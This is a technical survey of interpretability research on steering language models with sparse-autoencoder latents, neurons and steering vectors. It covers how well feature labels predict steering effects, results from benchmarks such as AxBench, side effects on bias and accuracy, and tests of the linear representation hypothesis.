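The output score measures only whether a latent promotes its own list of tokens. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of informal research notes, gives an example where that list doesn't help either. The features in the example come from a cross-layer transcoder. *Circuit Tracing*, an earlier Anthropic paper, describes this as a more interpretable component that researchers train to approximate a model's MLP layers.

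When a prompt asks for the colour of grass in one word, two features for "green", A and B, are active on the same token in similar middle layers. Both promote green-related tokens through the unembedding matrix, and both activate most strongly on similar texts, mainly code that mentions the colour. Yet inhibiting B changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting A does not change it.

The difference lies in what each feature feeds into. Later features read from the residual stream, so researchers can calculate how well the direction one feature writes matches the direction a later one reads. This match is called a virtual weight. Many large virtual weights connect features that are rarely active together, so they have little effect on ordinary text. Anthropic corrects for this by scaling each virtual weight by how the two features are active together, then ranks the downstream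 features by the result. In a simplified version, a virtual weight of 3 between features that are both active on 1% of tokens would count as 0.03, so it would rank below a virtual weight of 1 between features that are both active on 20% of tokens, which would count as 0.2.

Feature A's highest-ranked connections lead to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours in software. Feature B's highest-ranked connections lead to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model output "green". This suggests that A should matter when the model is asked for a hex code. When Anthropic asked the model for the hex code for green, inhibiting A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

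To see whether this generalises, Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike, where inhibiting exactly one of them changed the model's answer to a given prompt. In one group, the prompt asks for the colour of a sapphire. One candidate turned out to concern colours in general and another the red–green–blue triple used in code, and only the one for naming the colour blue changed the answer. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in each group from most to least likely to have an effect. If the right feature comes in position k out of n, its normalised rank is

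(k − 1) / (n − 1)

so 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, 0.457 corresponds to an average position of about 2.8 and 0.355 to about 2.4, compared with 3 for guessing. The usual evidence for a label was nearly useless here, and downstream connections helped a little. But Anthropic chose groups whose features were hard to tell apart using the usual evidence, so the test doesn't show how often such evidence fails in general. With only ten groups, a few different guesses could also change the order of the rows. Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. In the same notes, Anthropic also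 applies the method to a set of "desperation" features in a safety test.

### Wrong, incomplete or unused

When steering doesn't have the effect that a feature's label predicts, the label may be wrong or incomplete, or the model may not be using the feature on that prompt. Each explanation calls for a different check.

Better test sentences can expose a wrong label without any steering, because a wrong label doesn't correctly describe even the texts that activate the latent. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent looking for a latent for cats found a candidate that had a strength of 33 on sentences about cats. The agent then tested it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", where its strength was 44 and 25. The latent responds to the letters "cat", so the agent rejected it.

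An incomplete label is true of the activating texts but leaves out part of the effect, or the conditions under which the effect appears. Collecting more activating texts of the same kind won't show what is missing. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B whose activating texts contain an AI's disclaimers about itself, such as that it has no feelings. Subtracting the latent's direction at moderate strength reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61%, as the label predicts. But it also raised the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" from 6% to 100%. The text was as varied as without steering, so this wasn't a sign of the model breaking down.

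The label of a similar latent in Qwen3-1.7B suggests that adding its direction should keep disclaimers frequent. Instead, their share fell from 88% to 34%, and the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. This case is weaker evidence, because only 12 of the 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and had a normally varied vocabulary. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 latents most specific to the model's introspective answers and found no other example of a coherent switch in Qwen.

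Feature A illustrates both an incomplete label and an unused feature. The label "green" is incomplete because it omits the hex codes. On the grass prompt, the feature is active but seems to play no part in the answer, which is specific to that prompt and would be true even with a perfect label. But an unchanged answer doesn't quite prove that the feature is unused. The probability of the answer "Green" may have fallen without another answer overtaking it, or other features may have compensated for the loss. Researchers can check whether the probability fell by measuring it. They can also look for a prompt on which the feature should matter, as Anthropic did with the hex question.

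A latent can also steer a concept that never activates it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found this in a toy network whose true features were known. Two features that rarely occur together can share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. A latent along that dimension is active for one of them and zero for the other, because the encoder doesn't output negative values. Ablating the latent when the second feature is present therefore does nothing, but subtracting its direction adds the second feature to the state. In five such pairs, the latent was effective for steering a feature it could not detect. A label based on the inputs that activate the latent would not have mentioned that feature. Bal also checked a public SAE for GPT-2 small, where seven latents matched the direction of one of 83 test concepts. One of the seven was inactive when its concept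 was present, but seven latents are too few to estimate how common this is.

### One latent, many effects

A label such as "promotes hair" implies that the latent has much the same effect wherever it is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tests whether this holds at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, using three kinds of SAE. The experiment sets a latent to zero in up to 64 contexts where it is active and records how the logit of every token in the vocabulary changes, which gives one vector of changes per context. The average cosine similarity between these vectors is 1 if they all point the same way and close to 0 if they have little in common.

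Suppose that removing a latent lowers only the score for "France" on one prompt and only the score for "Japan" on another. The description "promotes the country that the prompt asks for" is correct for both effects, but the two vectors of score changes have a cosine similarity of 0.

The study compares factual latents with in-context latents. An automatic search had selected the factual latents for their ability to change which country the model assigns to a city. The in-context latents were active on at least 90% of examples of a task that the prompt defines, such as copying a word, applying an invented rule or translating. The counts below pool the three SAEs and include an in-context latent once for each task it was selected for.

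| Effect of removal across contexts | Factual latents | In-context latents |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 25 | 3 |
| Low-dimensional pattern | 2,032 | 3 |
| Other simple pattern | 26 | 0 |
| Diffuse | 2,589 | 74 |
| No category fitted | 5,960 | 159 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

Fewer than 0.3% of the factual latents had effects in a consistent direction. The in-context latents were hardly more consistent, but they clearly affected the model's performance. In one task, the prompt defined labels for sets of trigger words. Removing nine latents together cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, whereas removing nine other, similarly active latents left it at 94% on average.

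These results are a bigger problem for steering than for descriptions. A latent that helps with copying should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, and a description of that function could predict both. But adding a fixed vector can't make the model copy the right word unless later layers adapt the effect to the prompt. The test is also strict because it compares changes across the entire vocabulary. A latent that always raises the same ten tokens could still fail if its effects on thousands of others varied. More than half of the latents in both groups fitted no category, so their effects remain uncharacterised.

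### Do better-described latents steer better?

If more interpretable SAEs were also better for steering, developers could choose an SAE by how interpretable it is. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe each of 1,000 latents per SAE and use the description to predict which new texts would activate the latent. They scored steering on 100 latents per SAE with AxBench's procedure, which rewards text that expresses the concept, follows the instruction and stays fluent.

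They then compared the SAEs in pairs using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the more interpretable SAE always steers better, −1 if it always steers worse, and 0 if there is no relation. Kendall's τ was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE therefore steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Even this modest agreement may partly reflect sparsity, which can affect both scores. Among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token, τ was 0.54, but at about 520 it was −0.22, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Across comparisons at equal sparsity, τ averaged 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. The comparison is also between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether, within one SAE, latents with more accurate descriptions steer better.

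Many latents barely affect the output, which might have hidden a stronger relation. Wang and colleagues therefore selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. This measure does not depend on which token that is or on the latent's label. With this selection, average steering scores rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B, and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. Selecting by output score gave 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255 on the same three models, in that order.

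Wang and colleagues' method scores about 30% higher than selecting latents by output score. The 52.5% advantage they report is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. They also kept the best-performing subset of latents for each SAE, which favours their method if they chose that subset using the same scores.

With the selected latents, τ fell to 0.08 (interval −0.06 to 0.22), so there is no clear sign that more interpretable SAEs steer better among latents that affect the output. The intervals before and after selection overlap, so the evidence that the relation is weak is stronger than the evidence that selection weakened it. One would expect a weak relation if the interpretability score measures only how well a description predicts activity.

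Tan and colleagues studied the same gap from the perspective of someone searching for a latent. They gave ten AI agents 20 concepts each, including Portuguese, job postings and clinical symptoms, and asked them to find the best latent for each concept among 131,072 in an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The agents could write test sentences and see the activations, but they couldn't steer the model. The researchers then scored each choice from 0 to 100 on how well its activations separated texts about the concept from other texts, and separately on how far steering with it raised the concept's presence above the levels seen with no steering and with a random direction.

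Kimi K3, the best agent for separation, scored 92.9, close to the 98.9 for latents that human experts selected. Grok 4.6, the best for steering, scored only 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' latents. Choosing latents by their activations thus worked much better for detection than for steering. Some of the experts' latents came from public presets for steering, so their advantage was not due only to their judgement.

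In the individual searches for Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 found latents that separated the language well, with scores of 92 to 100. Steering with them scored 84 to 89, close to the experts' 85. Claude Opus 5 chose a latent that activated less strongly on a Portuguese sentence (3.8) than on its English translation (4.5), and steering with it produced no Portuguese. This latent didn't track Portuguese in the first place, so a wrong label explains the failure better than a correlation without causal influence, which is how Tan and colleagues present such failures. In this example, the activation tests predicted the effect of steering well when the agent read them correctly.

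Evidence of close agreement between description and effect also comes from outside language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) measures how SAE latents respond when the camera image is edited to turn a green light red, or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian. Amplifying the latents that responded most tended to change braking in the expected direction. These latents were selected for their strong response, not sampled at random. Braking is also a single quantity, so the comparison can't detect the kind of side effects that appear when a latent affects many thousands of possible tokens.

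## Steering benchmarks: how much control, and what else changes

Steering with a latent can have the effect the latent's description predicts and still be a poor way to control a model. The steered text may no longer answer the question, or a one-line instruction in the prompt may work better. Benchmarks check for these problems by comparing several methods on the same concepts and prompts, and some also measure unintended changes in behaviour.

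### Three scores in one

Several later studies reuse the scoring that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, introduced. A steered model answers an everyday instruction, and another language model gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three counts: whether the target concept is present (c), whether the answer follows the instruction (i), and whether it is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

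3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. A fluent essay about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the user's question gets 2, 0 and 2 points and scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 1.33.

In AxBench, an answer with no zero on any count scores at least 1 overall. Answers steered with SAE latents averaged 0.165, so at least 83% of them must have scored zero on at least one count. The average doesn't show which count they failed, because steering that is too weak leaves out the concept, steering that is too strong stops the model from following the instruction, and both score zero.

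For every steering method that Wu and colleagues tried, the instruction score fell as the strength rose. The concept score rose and then fell in the earlier layers, but mostly kept rising in the later ones. For each concept, they tried 14 strengths on five instructions, picked the strength with the best overall score, and reported its score on five other instructions. This is a fair way to give each method its best setting, but it shows results at only one strength per concept. A developer who needs the model to follow instructions reliably would choose a lower strength, where the ranking of methods could differ.

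### Where SAE latents stood in AxBench

The benchmark has 500 concepts, all taken from public labels of SAE latents, and covers two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For the methods that need training data, Wu and colleagues created 144 examples per concept. Half of these are answers that a language model wrote to include the concept.

The prompting baseline gives the model an instruction, also written by a language model, to work the concept into every answer. LoRA trains small additions to the weights, and LoReFT trains an edit to the activations. ReFT-r1, which the paper introduced, trains a single vector both to detect the concept and to make the example answers more likely. At run time, this vector is added to the activations, just as a difference-of-means vector would be.

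The table shows averages over the four layers. Detection is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen text with the concept above a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
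| SAE latent with the concept as its public label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to produce the example answers | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE latents, and even a difference of means scored 45% higher than the latents. The gap between prompting and SAE latents was wider in the larger model, where prompting rose to about 1.07 while SAE latents stayed below 0.2.

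How well a method detected concepts barely predicted how well it steered. The probe detected concepts as well as any other method but was close to useless for producing them, another example of the predict/control discrepancy. When Wu and colleagues replaced each labelled latent with the one that best detected the concept in the training examples, detection improved greatly but steering got slightly worse.

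Taking the concepts from SAE labels probably puts SAEs at a disadvantage. The other methods learn from text written to fit the label, so they learn whatever the label describes. The SAE latent's direction is fixed beforehand, so a wrong label lowers only the SAE's score. Wu and colleagues accept that the public labels lean towards single tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this explains part of SAEs' poor result.

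### How later methods changed the ranking

Selecting latents by output score had already raised SAE results on AxBench, though only for concepts whose latents passed the threshold. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) also replaced the latents' labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball". They treated each latent in two layers of Gemma-2-9B as a classifier that predicts a tag when the latent is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. After dropping rare tags and latents with an output score below 0.001, they kept the latent–tag pairs with the best agreement, up to 50 per site.

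On several sites, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though not as well as prompting. The comparison with LoRA is only rough, because LoRA was scored on the old concepts and the tags may be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The concept scores are better evidence, because steering came close to prompting on them, whereas there was a clear gap with the public labels. Jørgensen and Hansen's selected latents still beat random latents when scored against the old public labels, so choosing better latents accounts for some of the gain, independently of relabelling.

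Dropping the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so latents chosen purely by what activates them steered well here. In AxBench, the latents that best detected each concept did not. A likely reason is that AxBench required a latent for each of 500 given concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen could discard any tag without a good match. Their result shows that an SAE contains some latents that are both well described and useful for steering, but not that a developer will find one for the particular concept they need.

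They also noticed that the judge gave a concept score of zero to some answers that plainly contained the target topic, so the benchmark's absolute scores may be too low. They still regard steering as "controlled damage" to a model, more useful for checking labels than for running a product.

Combining many latents is another way to raise the score. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, wanted a model to ask a particular type of question about a topic, for instance about its causes or about alternatives. The method compares how often each latent is active in two sets of text. If the two rates are p and q, the latent's activity reveals

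H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

bits about which set an activation came from, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A latent active half of the time in one set and a tenth of the time in the other reveals about 0.15 bits. Morise adds these up over all latents and uses the SAE's own weights to estimate which combination of latents would bring the starting text closest to the target type. A limit on how far the combination moves the activity away from that of general text is meant to protect fluency.

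On Gemma-2-9B, steering with 100 latents per vector produced the intended type more often than a written instruction did for five of the seven types, with a format and fluency score of at least 4.9 out of 5. Morise reports the best result over 34 combinations of strength and limit, which favours methods with many settings. The task is also far narrower than AxBench's. Since the method never uses the latents' labels, its success is evidence that SAE directions are useful for building steering vectors, but not that the labels are right.

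These studies use different concepts and layers, so their results can't be merged into a new ranking. Together, they suggest that AxBench's original figure understates how well selected or combined latents can steer a model, though prompting still leads on AxBench itself.

### Single neurons as steering vectors

Researchers train SAEs because they expected single neurons to be too muddled to use. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) tested that expectation. It calls an MLP neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. The context determines whether the neuron adds the vector and how much of it.

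A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons in open-weight models, using the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions, and a readout of what each neuron's output vector contributes to the model's output. These vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did, without any training or labelled examples. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

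The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, gives an example of why the readout matters. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" whether the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description, which is based on when it activates, doesn't mention John. The neuron adds "John" when its activation is negative, so adding its vector with a positive sign would steer the model away from "John".

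A neuron like this has a consistent output, though it looks muddled to researchers who consider only the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much newer model than those in AxBench. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised its prediction loss by 2.9%. Given their written description of a neuron, a judge could tell text that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy.

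Neurons can also steer a model, and they are already part of it, which weakens the argument that SAE latents must be the model's real units because they can steer it. But steering can't prove that neurons are the real units either, since quite different vectors can have much the same effect. Steering also tests only the effect of adding a vector. For removing something, a method that combines the effects of many neurons into one direction could still be more convenient, because Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

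### What a low score can mean

A latent may score badly because its description is wrong, another latent would have been a better choice, the edit is crude, or the concept has no single direction. The overall score can't distinguish between these causes, but comparing methods can rule some out.

ReFT-r1 and the SAE latents were tested on the same concepts and layers, and both steer by adding a vector to the activations. If ReFT-r1 steers a concept and the SAE latent doesn't, then adding a vector can work for that concept, and the problem must be the latent, its label, or the SAE's lack of a suitable latent. This applies to many of the 500 concepts, since ReFT-r1's average score was more than three times as high. Its success doesn't show that the model itself represents those concepts along ReFT-r1's vectors, because those vectors were trained to produce the desired text.

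In AxBench, a wrong description is hard to distinguish from a bad choice of latent, because the label determines both the latent tested and the criterion the judge applies. Distinguishing them requires changing one and keeping the other, as Jørgensen and Hansen did when they scored their selected latents against the old labels. Similarly, testing for a crude edit requires keeping the latent and its description but changing how the edit is made, as Luo and colleagues did with their diffusion model.

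The hardest claim to establish is that a concept has no single direction, because a failed search may have missed one that exists. In the last row of the AxBench table, the vector trained only to produce the example answers scored 0.026, although ReFT-r1 found far better vectors from the same data. LoReFT's lead over ReFT-r1 could mean that some concepts need more than one direction, but its edit also differs in other ways. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) advises against assuming that concepts correspond to directions.

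### Effects outside the target

Steering a model towards baseball could also make it more biased without lowering its AxBench score, as long as its answers stayed fluent and on topic. Goyal and Daumé distinguish three things that steering should preserve: fluency and unrelated abilities, behaviour closely related to the target, and that related behaviour when the inputs change. The benchmark *SteeringControl* (2025) goes beyond the first by measuring how steering to reduce bias, harmful output or hallucination affects other behaviour, such as flattery and everyday moral judgement.

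Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early attempt to measure such effects. Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 latents related to social bias and political views, at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed close to normal for all 29 latents at strengths between −5 and 5, but dropped sharply outside that range.

Within that range, some effects matched the descriptions. Moving the latent for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. But the same latent also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while the immigration latent changed that share by only 3.9 points. The anti-abortion latent did not appear to be active in texts about immigration, so more examples of what activates it would not have revealed this effect. "Conservative positions"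 might have been a better description of its output.

Steering with the latent labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The label names a topic, and Anthropic points out that knowing the topic isn't enough to predict whether steering will increase or reduce the bias. Amplifying either the latent for neutrality or the one for multiple perspectives lowered bias scores in all nine categories tested. The multiple perspectives latent did so without reducing accuracy on the bias questions, and it lowered the age bias score by 17% but the overall score by only about 3%.

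These figures are noisy because Anthropic estimated each probability from ten sampled answers, and they cover 29 latents out of millions. In a small comparison, prompting and steering had similar side effects, so the spillover between political topics may not be specific to SAEs.

Steering can also lower a bias score without mainly suppressing stereotypes. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, which the aggregate score did not reveal.

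### Behaviour gained and accuracy lost

Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, turns a request such as "be funny" into an edit. It generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds SAE latents that distinguish them, and sets a value for each latent. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 14 requests on 171 MMLU questions, asking two Llama models to explain their reasoning before they answered. Another model scored the explanations for the requested behaviour and for coherence, each out of 5.

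| Model and measure | No steering | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B: behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 8B: coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Llama 8B: accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B: behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 70B: coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Llama 70B: accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

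Compared with no steering, Auto Steer raised the behaviour score by about half a point on each model, but lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one. The effects varied widely between requests. Academic questions already elicit a professional tone, so requesting one added little. Requests for humour or emotion changed the text much more and lowered accuracy more. On the 8B model, accuracy fell to 32.2% when steering towards humour and to 24.7% when steering towards educational, accessible answers. The latter is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

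Some of this loss may come from formatting, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't mark it properly. A badly marked answer is still a failure for the user, but it doesn't mean the model had lost the knowledge. Coherence correlated only weakly with accuracy (about 0.3), so a benchmark that scores only coherence could miss much of the damage.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best balance, but on the 70B model it raised the behaviour score by only 0.02, and an intervention with almost no effect will preserve accuracy. They tested only one strength per request, so we can't tell from their results how accurate the model would be if Auto Steer were weakened to match the prompt's effect. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a smaller test of Auto Steer with 10 goals and 30 prompts, provides better evidence for prompting. Plain instructions produced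 the behaviour strongly without harming coherence, while Auto Steer had a weaker effect on the behaviour and lowered coherence by about 0.6 points.

### Can side effects be predicted?

It would help to predict which latents steer more cleanly without testing them all. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered with 300 latents in each of four models and measured each latent's stability and collateral. Stability is how similar a latent's effect on the logits is across contexts, calculated as the average absolute cosine similarity between its effect in each context and its mean effect. Collateral is the number of latents in a later layer that change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the logits.

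Duan then trained a simple regression to predict measures of stability and collateral from statistics that require no steering. These statistics include how close the latent's direction is to those of other latents, how often they are active together, and how strongly the latent promotes tokens through the unembedding matrix. On latents left out of training, the predictions had rank correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6 with the actual measures, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The regression could not predict one measure of stability in Gemma-2-2B.

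For a more practical test, Duan compared the latents that had the best predictions on new text with those that had the worst. The table gives the main selection rule for each model.

| Model | Stability, best | Stability, worst | Collateral, best | Collateral, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
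| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

GPT-2 was the only model in which the predictions picked out latents that were clearly better on both stability and collateral effects. In Pythia the predictions helped with stability, and in Llama they reduced collateral effects by about a quarter. In Gemma they reduced collateral effects by 4%, and the apparent loss of stability could be due to chance.

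The best single predictor of collateral was crowded directions in GPT-2, but a strong direct effect on the logits in Llama. The regression has to be trained on latents already steered in the same model, so it can reduce the number of steering tests but can't eliminate them. When Duan switched to an SAE with four times as many latents for the same Llama model, prediction still worked, but selection helped less reliably.

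Low collateral also doesn't mean that a latent is safe to use, because Duan counts changes in other latents, not changes in accuracy or bias, and the steering steps were small. In Gemma and Llama, even the latents with the best predictions had a stability of only about 0.2, so their effect in any one context had little in common with their average effect.

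## Experiments on strength, combination and context

Steering benchmarks mostly report results for one strength per concept and one vector at a time. Extending these results to other strengths or to combinations of vectors relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which predicts that adding more of a direction produces more of its concept and that adding two directions produces both concepts. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* notes that much work on steering implicitly assumes this hypothesis. In November 2026, Hewitt tested both predictions on common language models and found vectors that violate them.

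### One vector for four tasks

In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector v to steer a model to a different task at each of four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v affects only the first task, adding α₂v affects only the second, and so on. One of the tasks is to write in a negative tone. Gradient descent adjusts the vector to make example answers of the desired kind more likely. The training objective also includes a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Such penalties usually keep a steered model close to its normal predictions.

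The second experiment added two vectors that each steer well for a different task. Their sum steers for a third task unrelated to the first two.

Ordinary units can produce both effects. Let s be the strength along v, and let r(z) be z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Three units can then compute

A = r(s − 1) − 2r(s − 2) + r(s − 3)

which is 1 at s = 2 and zero below s = 1 and above s = 3. Three more units with thresholds at 3, 4 and 5 give an output B that is 1 at s = 4 and zero at s = 2. The same direction therefore produces A at one strength and B at twice that strength. For the sum, take two coordinates and three outputs:

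A = r(x₁ − x₂), B = r(x₂ − x₁), C = r(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| Edit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These toy outputs show only that an ordinary network can behave this way. A language model may do it by other means.

A researcher who tested v only at α₁ would see it steer cleanly for one task and probably name it after that task, but the name would be wrong at the other three strengths. Clean steering at a single strength is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents a concept, and a description tested at one strength needs retesting at any other.

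Combining vectors that were not trained to misbehave leads to much milder failures than performing an unrelated third task. With the common methods, each trait gets weaker as more vectors are added, and each combination needs new settings to balance strong traits against coherent text.

### What would make a direction natural?

One objection is that Hewitt used an optimiser to search for these vectors. Under the linear representation hypothesis, features are directions, but not every direction has to be a feature. In a space with thousands of dimensions, an optimiser may well find a vector that exploits quirks of the later layers. The behaviour of such a vector would be weak evidence about the directions the model formed in training.

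Hewitt sees no reason to call SAE directions or differences of means more natural than vectors trained by gradient descent. An average of activations in a high-dimensional space is an odd object too, and the trained vectors steer better with less damage to the text. Hewitt argues that anyone who relies on the distinction should define it formally and show that the definition avoids the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist and that some directions may really be linear in some contexts, but argues that this isn't enough for safety work to rely on.

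The point about steering quality is weak here, because steering well doesn't show that the model uses the vector. The demand for a definition is harder to answer. To settle the dispute, researchers would need a definition they could check before testing whether a direction scales and adds, or the hypothesis would be true by definition. The definition would also have to include most of the directions that people actually steer with, because a narrower one would protect the hypothesis from counterexamples but make it useless.

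If a "natural" vector is defined as one computed from ordinary activations, trained vectors are excluded, but nothing is guaranteed about how later layers respond. A different definition requires the vector to match an SAE latent. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE latents, covering four steering methods and five layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. The latent for the right concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. Either the vectors don't encode their concepts or the labelled latents are a poor standard, and the second explanation is plausible because public labels have known faults. Either way, this definition would exclude nearly all the steering vectors tested.

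A third option is to look at how strongly the later layers respond. Preliminary experiments on Gemma-2-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-1.7B turned an early-layer activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moved. They compared three kinds of direction:

- contrastive directions, which were differences of means between thirty matched prompts on each side, such as the same sentences in English and Mandarin;
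- SAE directions, from the latents most active on the prompt;
- random directions, which were differences between the activations of unrelated web texts.

Small turns had little effect in any direction, but contrastive directions began to have an effect at much smaller angles than the others. Most SAE directions did no better than random ones. In Gemma, the pattern also held when the researchers added vectors without fixing the length, measured the change in output probabilities instead, or edited a later layer. In Qwen, a turn of about 20 degrees produced the highest share of Mandarin in the output, about 80%.

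This counts against part of Hewitt's answer, since later layers evidently respond differently to a difference of means than to an arbitrary direction. The result doesn't support SAE directions in the same way, but the comparison isn't quite even, because a change of language is much broader than what a single latent usually represents. The experiments also left out vectors trained to steer. Earlier work had optimised directions to have a large downstream effect and found that they acted as steering vectors, so Hewitt's vectors might pass this test as well. Even for contrastive directions, the effect isn't proportional to strength, because the response is nearly flat at first and the share of Mandarin falls again after its peak.

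Fixing the length of an activation doesn't make an edit natural either. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* reports that the length of ordinary activations typically varies by 10 to 15% in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen, and that Gemma's activations differ widely in length.

A better definition would probably tie a direction to a range of strengths. A direction would be natural over a range if ordinary inputs that differ in the concept also differ along the direction by amounts in that range, and if patching in that difference changes the output in the same way as changing the input. Hewitt's first vector would qualify only if ordinary text for the four tasks put the model at four points along the same line. If it did, intensity as scaling would fail for a natural feature. Otherwise, the counterexample would involve states that ordinary text doesn't produce, which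 matter a great deal for steering but much less for how the unmodified model represents concepts.

### The same vector on different prompts

Keeping the strength fixed doesn't make the effect constant. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how much it varies between inputs. They built difference-of-means vectors for Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat, both now long out of date, from questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the target behaviour. For each question x, the model's propensity is

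m(x) = logit of the answer with the behaviour − logit of the other answer

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines steerability as the slope of the best-fit line for average propensity against steering strength. If the average propensity is −1 at strength −1, 0.5 at strength 0 and 2 at strength 1, the steerability is 1.5. Using the slope separates the effect of steering from the model's existing preference.

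An average slope can hide questions on which the vector pushes the model the wrong way. If the slope is 2 on seven questions out of ten and −1 on the other three, the average is still 1.1. Tan and colleagues called this reversal anti-steerability and found it on a substantial share of real inputs. Even a separate slope for each question would miss what Hewitt found, because a straight line can't show that a vector has a different kind of effect at another strength.

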